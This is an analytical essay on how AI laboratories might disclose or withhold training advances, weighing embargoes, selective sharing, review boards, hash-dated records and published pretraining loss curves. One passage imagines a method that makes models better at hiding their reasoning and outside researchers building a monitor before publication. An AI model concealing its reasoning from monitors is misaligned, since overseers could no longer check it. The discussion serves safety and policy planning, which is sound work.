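OpenAI borrowed the idea from computer security, where it is now usually called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker writes a patch, and the two sides publish an account of the flaw when the patch is ready. A deadline discourages the maker from stalling. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no patch. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days for the patch and usually another 30 for people to install it.

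In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people to a fake version of their bank's website. Engineers from several companies met secretly at Microsoft in March, and on 8 July the companies released patches together. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them published a correct guess 13 days later, but by then many organisations had installed the patch.

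The months of secrecy helped because engineers spent them repairing the flaw. If they had done nothing, the delay would only have postponed the attacks. The patch also made secrecy harder to maintain, since it gave experts a good reason to look for the flaw, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave competitors a reason to look for its method.

### What would have to happen during a delay

A training method can't be patched the way a software vulnerability can. When DeepMind holds back a sensitive paper for six months, nobody is responsible for making it safer to publish by the end of that period.

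Other laboratories may also end the delay early. In an earlier example, a withheld method became public after eight months on average because somebody else found and published it. If the chance of this is the same every month, an embargo of $d$ months delays publication by an average of

$$8\left(1 - e^{-d/8}\right) \text{ months}$$

A six-month embargo gains 4.2 months, a one-year embargo 6.2, and permanent secrecy 8. A laboratory can therefore get about half the benefit of permanent secrecy from a six-month embargo, after which outsiders can check the work. The value of those 4.2 months depends on how people use them.

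Governments could use the time to repair a law that the method would undermine. California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations of training compute to decide which models count as frontier models. If the method has a compute-equivalent gain of $G$, the threshold has to fall from $T$ to

$$T' = \frac{T}{G}$$

to cover the same models. For a result like Chinchilla, with a gain of about two, it would fall to $5 \times 10^{25}$. The laboratory could explain the method to officials privately and publish it after they had changed the law.

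This problem has already arisen. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the company had been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to $10^{25}$. That would keep the strongest models under supervision, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time or make the race less close.

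Safety researchers could also prepare if they had advance notice of what was coming. Suppose Alder's new method produces models that are better at hiding their reasoning. Alder could let a few outside researchers study those models, and publish the method once the researchers had a working monitor. Publication would then depend on a result instead of a date. But nobody can guarantee that result, and a company that profits from secrecy has little incentive to hurry. To address this, Alder could also commit to publishing if another laboratory disclosed the method first, since secrecy would then achieve nothing.

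Alder could use the delay to test its own models more carefully. If it spends the time training a stronger model instead, its rivals will get the method later, when AI is more capable and a careless developer can do more damage.

### Leaving out details and choosing recipients

Biologists tried to combine omission with selective sharing in 2011. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that it might also spread between people. An American advisory board recommended that journals print the conclusions without the methods, and that scientists with a good reason to see the methods receive them privately. Nobody managed to set up a workable system for deciding who qualified. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing them, and both soon appeared in full.

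AI laboratories would find selective sharing easier in some respects. Very few organisations can use a frontier training method, and outside evaluators already work inside some companies. Anthropic's selected partners had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before an open-weight model had a similar ability to attack software, long enough to find and repair many flaws. But the experts best able to check a training method often work for the competitors who would gain most from it. A laboratory might also choose only friendly recipients, whose approval would be worth little.

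Leaving out part of a method works best when that part is hard to work out, as Alder's scoring rule would be. OpenAI omitted the method when it announced o1, and DeepSeek had a comparable model 130 days later. Omitting the method would have been almost useless for Chinchilla, because the model's size and the amount of training text revealed it.

### Review boards, questionnaires and dated records

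Someone must decide which of these methods to use. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2023 that each laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board that includes people from its safety and security teams. Researchers would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a finding or sharing a model.

Wasil and colleagues distinguish accidents, misuse and structural risks, such as pressure to race. Reviewers using a form that covered only misuse would have approved the Chinchilla paper in minutes. To catch a result like that, they would have to ask how much compute the method saves, which rivals could use it, and how soon those rivals would probably find it themselves. Researchers could estimate the compute savings fairly accurately from their own experiments, but they would mostly be guessing at the other two answers.

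A board of employees also has limited independence. Its members know the research well, but their company has a commercial interest in what they decide. If the board can only advise, the company may overrule it whenever an important product is at stake. Outside members would help, but more people would then know the secret. A board that meets only when a paper is ready also can't influence how the company uses the method before then.

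Wasil and colleagues' remaining proposal, "responsive access", deals with credit. Researchers often publish early because they fear that somebody else will publish first. Under this proposal, a laboratory would store its findings in private repositories that record the date of each one, so that scientists could later prove they had made a discovery first. Szilard's circle hoped to do something similar with dated manuscripts in 1939.

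A laboratory can use a hash function to prove later that it had a paper by a certain date, without anyone having to trust whoever keeps the records. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody can practically reconstruct the paper from the string, but changing a single comma in the paper would produce a different string. If the laboratory publishes the string in 2026 and releases the paper in 2030, anyone can calculate the paper's string and confirm that the laboratory had exactly that paper in 2026.

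Proof of this kind is a partial substitute for publishing. Other scientists can't cite or build on a secret paper, and a young researcher may need a reputation before 2030. If a rival publishes the same idea in 2027, most readers will give the rival the credit. The repository would also be very attractive to thieves, so each laboratory would be safer keeping its own papers and depositing only the strings with someone else.

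If several laboratories kept dated records, an auditor allowed to read the papers could also measure how long each result took to appear elsewhere. Laboratories now have to guess this delay when they estimate how much a publication would speed up their rivals.

### OpenAI's loss figures

A laboratory can also publish how good its models are without explaining how it made them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Its charts cover 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, one of them still unreleased. They show each model's loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning makes it a useful assistant. OpenAI measured the loss of every model on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

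The loss was about 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for the unreleased model. Because loss is an average of $-\log p$, $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens. That mean rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

OpenAI didn't disclose how it had achieved this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the company's openness but wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods. This would help forecasters, and also a rival deciding whether to buy more chips or hire more researchers.

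Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he published them because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

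METR found that the pace had changed sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The time the unreleased model's successors would need to get from 0.732 to 0.70 is therefore

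$$\frac{0.032}{0.156} \approx 0.21 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.032}{0.022} \approx 1.5 \text{ years}$$

at the new and old rates respectively. A government that trusted the new trend would expect OpenAI to reach Pachocki's range early in 2027, while one relying on the old trend would expect this in 2028. Officials could learn this from a short list of numbers, and no competitor learned a training method from it.

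### Whether the trend is real

The factor of seven is uncertain, with METR's estimates ranging from about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend. METR also found no matching break in two indexes that combine many ability tests. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, that models also differ in how well they use long answers. If so, a model's test scores could improve without much change in its loss, or vice versa.

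The forum user gw (2026) argued for a less dramatic explanation of the break in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 similarly. If this is right, the steep fall reflects catching up, and extending the line into 2027 would be a mistake.

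Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell at about 0.04 a year, to 0.225 for an unreleased model by November 2026. So two companies have sped up, though Anthropic's change is much smaller.

The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its test used only a small amount of text. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the chart's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but didn't rule it out.

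### Comparing one laboratory with another

Common limits require figures that mean the same thing at every company, and at present they don't. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 over the whole passage. If one company divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,750, their average losses are

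$$\frac{1000}{1250} = 0.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1000}{1750} \approx 0.57$$

The second model looks far better and seems much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that researchers can easily adjust for this, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

Differences between the companies' test texts are harder to adjust for. OpenAI won't want to hand competitors its private code, and a public test would soon end up in somebody's training data. A neutral body could keep one secret text and test everyone's models on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that until something like that exists, outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

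Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki 12 days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it. One is that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 versus 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

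Kaplan also worries that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. A cap on pretraining might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. The worry about manipulation matters for disclosure generally, because companies have little reason to falsify their figures until a limit depends on them.

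### What rivals learn from a measurement

Publishing such figures could make the race more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster often becomes more likely when teams learn one another's capabilities. Wasil and colleagues add that developers respond to how close they think the race is, as well as to how close it really is.

Pachocki wants an agreement, but the teams in the model can't make one. Laboratories are unlikely to accept a limit if they can't tell where they stand or whether others are complying. If the figures make an effective limit possible, that limit could reduce the risk by more than the extra knowledge raises it. If negotiations fail, the laboratories will still know more about one another than before.

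The two companies' losses aren't comparable, so neither can use them to work out exactly how far ahead or behind it is. This makes the figures less likely to intensify the race, but also less useful for setting a common limit. A neutral test would remove both effects. As a compromise, an independent body could collect comparable figures and publish only whether each company is within the limit. The public would then lose the early warning that METR found in OpenAI's data, unless each company also kept publishing its own curve.

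So far, disclosure has led to more disclosure. Kaplan answered "in kind" with Anthropic's losses since the first Claude, including three unreleased models. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This is encouraging, but two weeks is a short time, and a company that had decided to speed up in response probably wouldn't announce it.

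In its reply, Anthropic also revealed that its best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although it tested the two companies' models under different conditions. OpenAI may reasonably conclude that it is behind.

The disclosure about training compute could matter even more, because it affects developers further behind the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, takes about 116 days to perform $10^{26}$. Companies that had assumed frontier models required far larger training runs now know that some didn't, and that better methods are worth looking for. Regulators needed the same fact to see that their threshold was too high. Anthropic could have told them privately, but then nobody else could have used it in the public debate over the law.

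### One result under each option

Suppose a laboratory makes a discovery like Chinchilla's, which is easy to remember and halves the compute for a typical large model. The table shows what three groups would learn about it and when.

| What the laboratory does | Rivals | Outside safety researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | The method, at once | The method, at once, with enough data to find errors | At once, that their compute thresholds are too high |
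| Publishes the paper but releases the models in stages | The method, at once | The method at once, and the models over several months | The same, plus evidence about misuse after each stage |
| Delays the paper by six months | The method after six months, or sooner through a leak or rediscovery | The same as rivals | Nothing until then, unless the laboratory briefs them |
| Reports the saving but omits the method | At once, that training can cost half as much; the method probably within months | That the saving exists, with no way to check it | The size of the saving, at once |
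| Tells vetted recipients | Nothing at first; the method if somebody leaks it | The method at once for those chosen; nothing for the rest | The method at once, if officials are among the recipients |
| Sends the paper to a review board | Whatever the board approves, probably weeks later | The same as rivals | The same, unless the board has to notify them |
| Keeps a dated private record | At most that a secret exists, until the laboratory opens the record | The same as rivals | The same, unless an auditor may read it |
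| Publishes only its models' losses | With the next model, that something has improved, and a reason to find out what | How fast models are improving, but not why | With the next model, that progress is faster than they had assumed |
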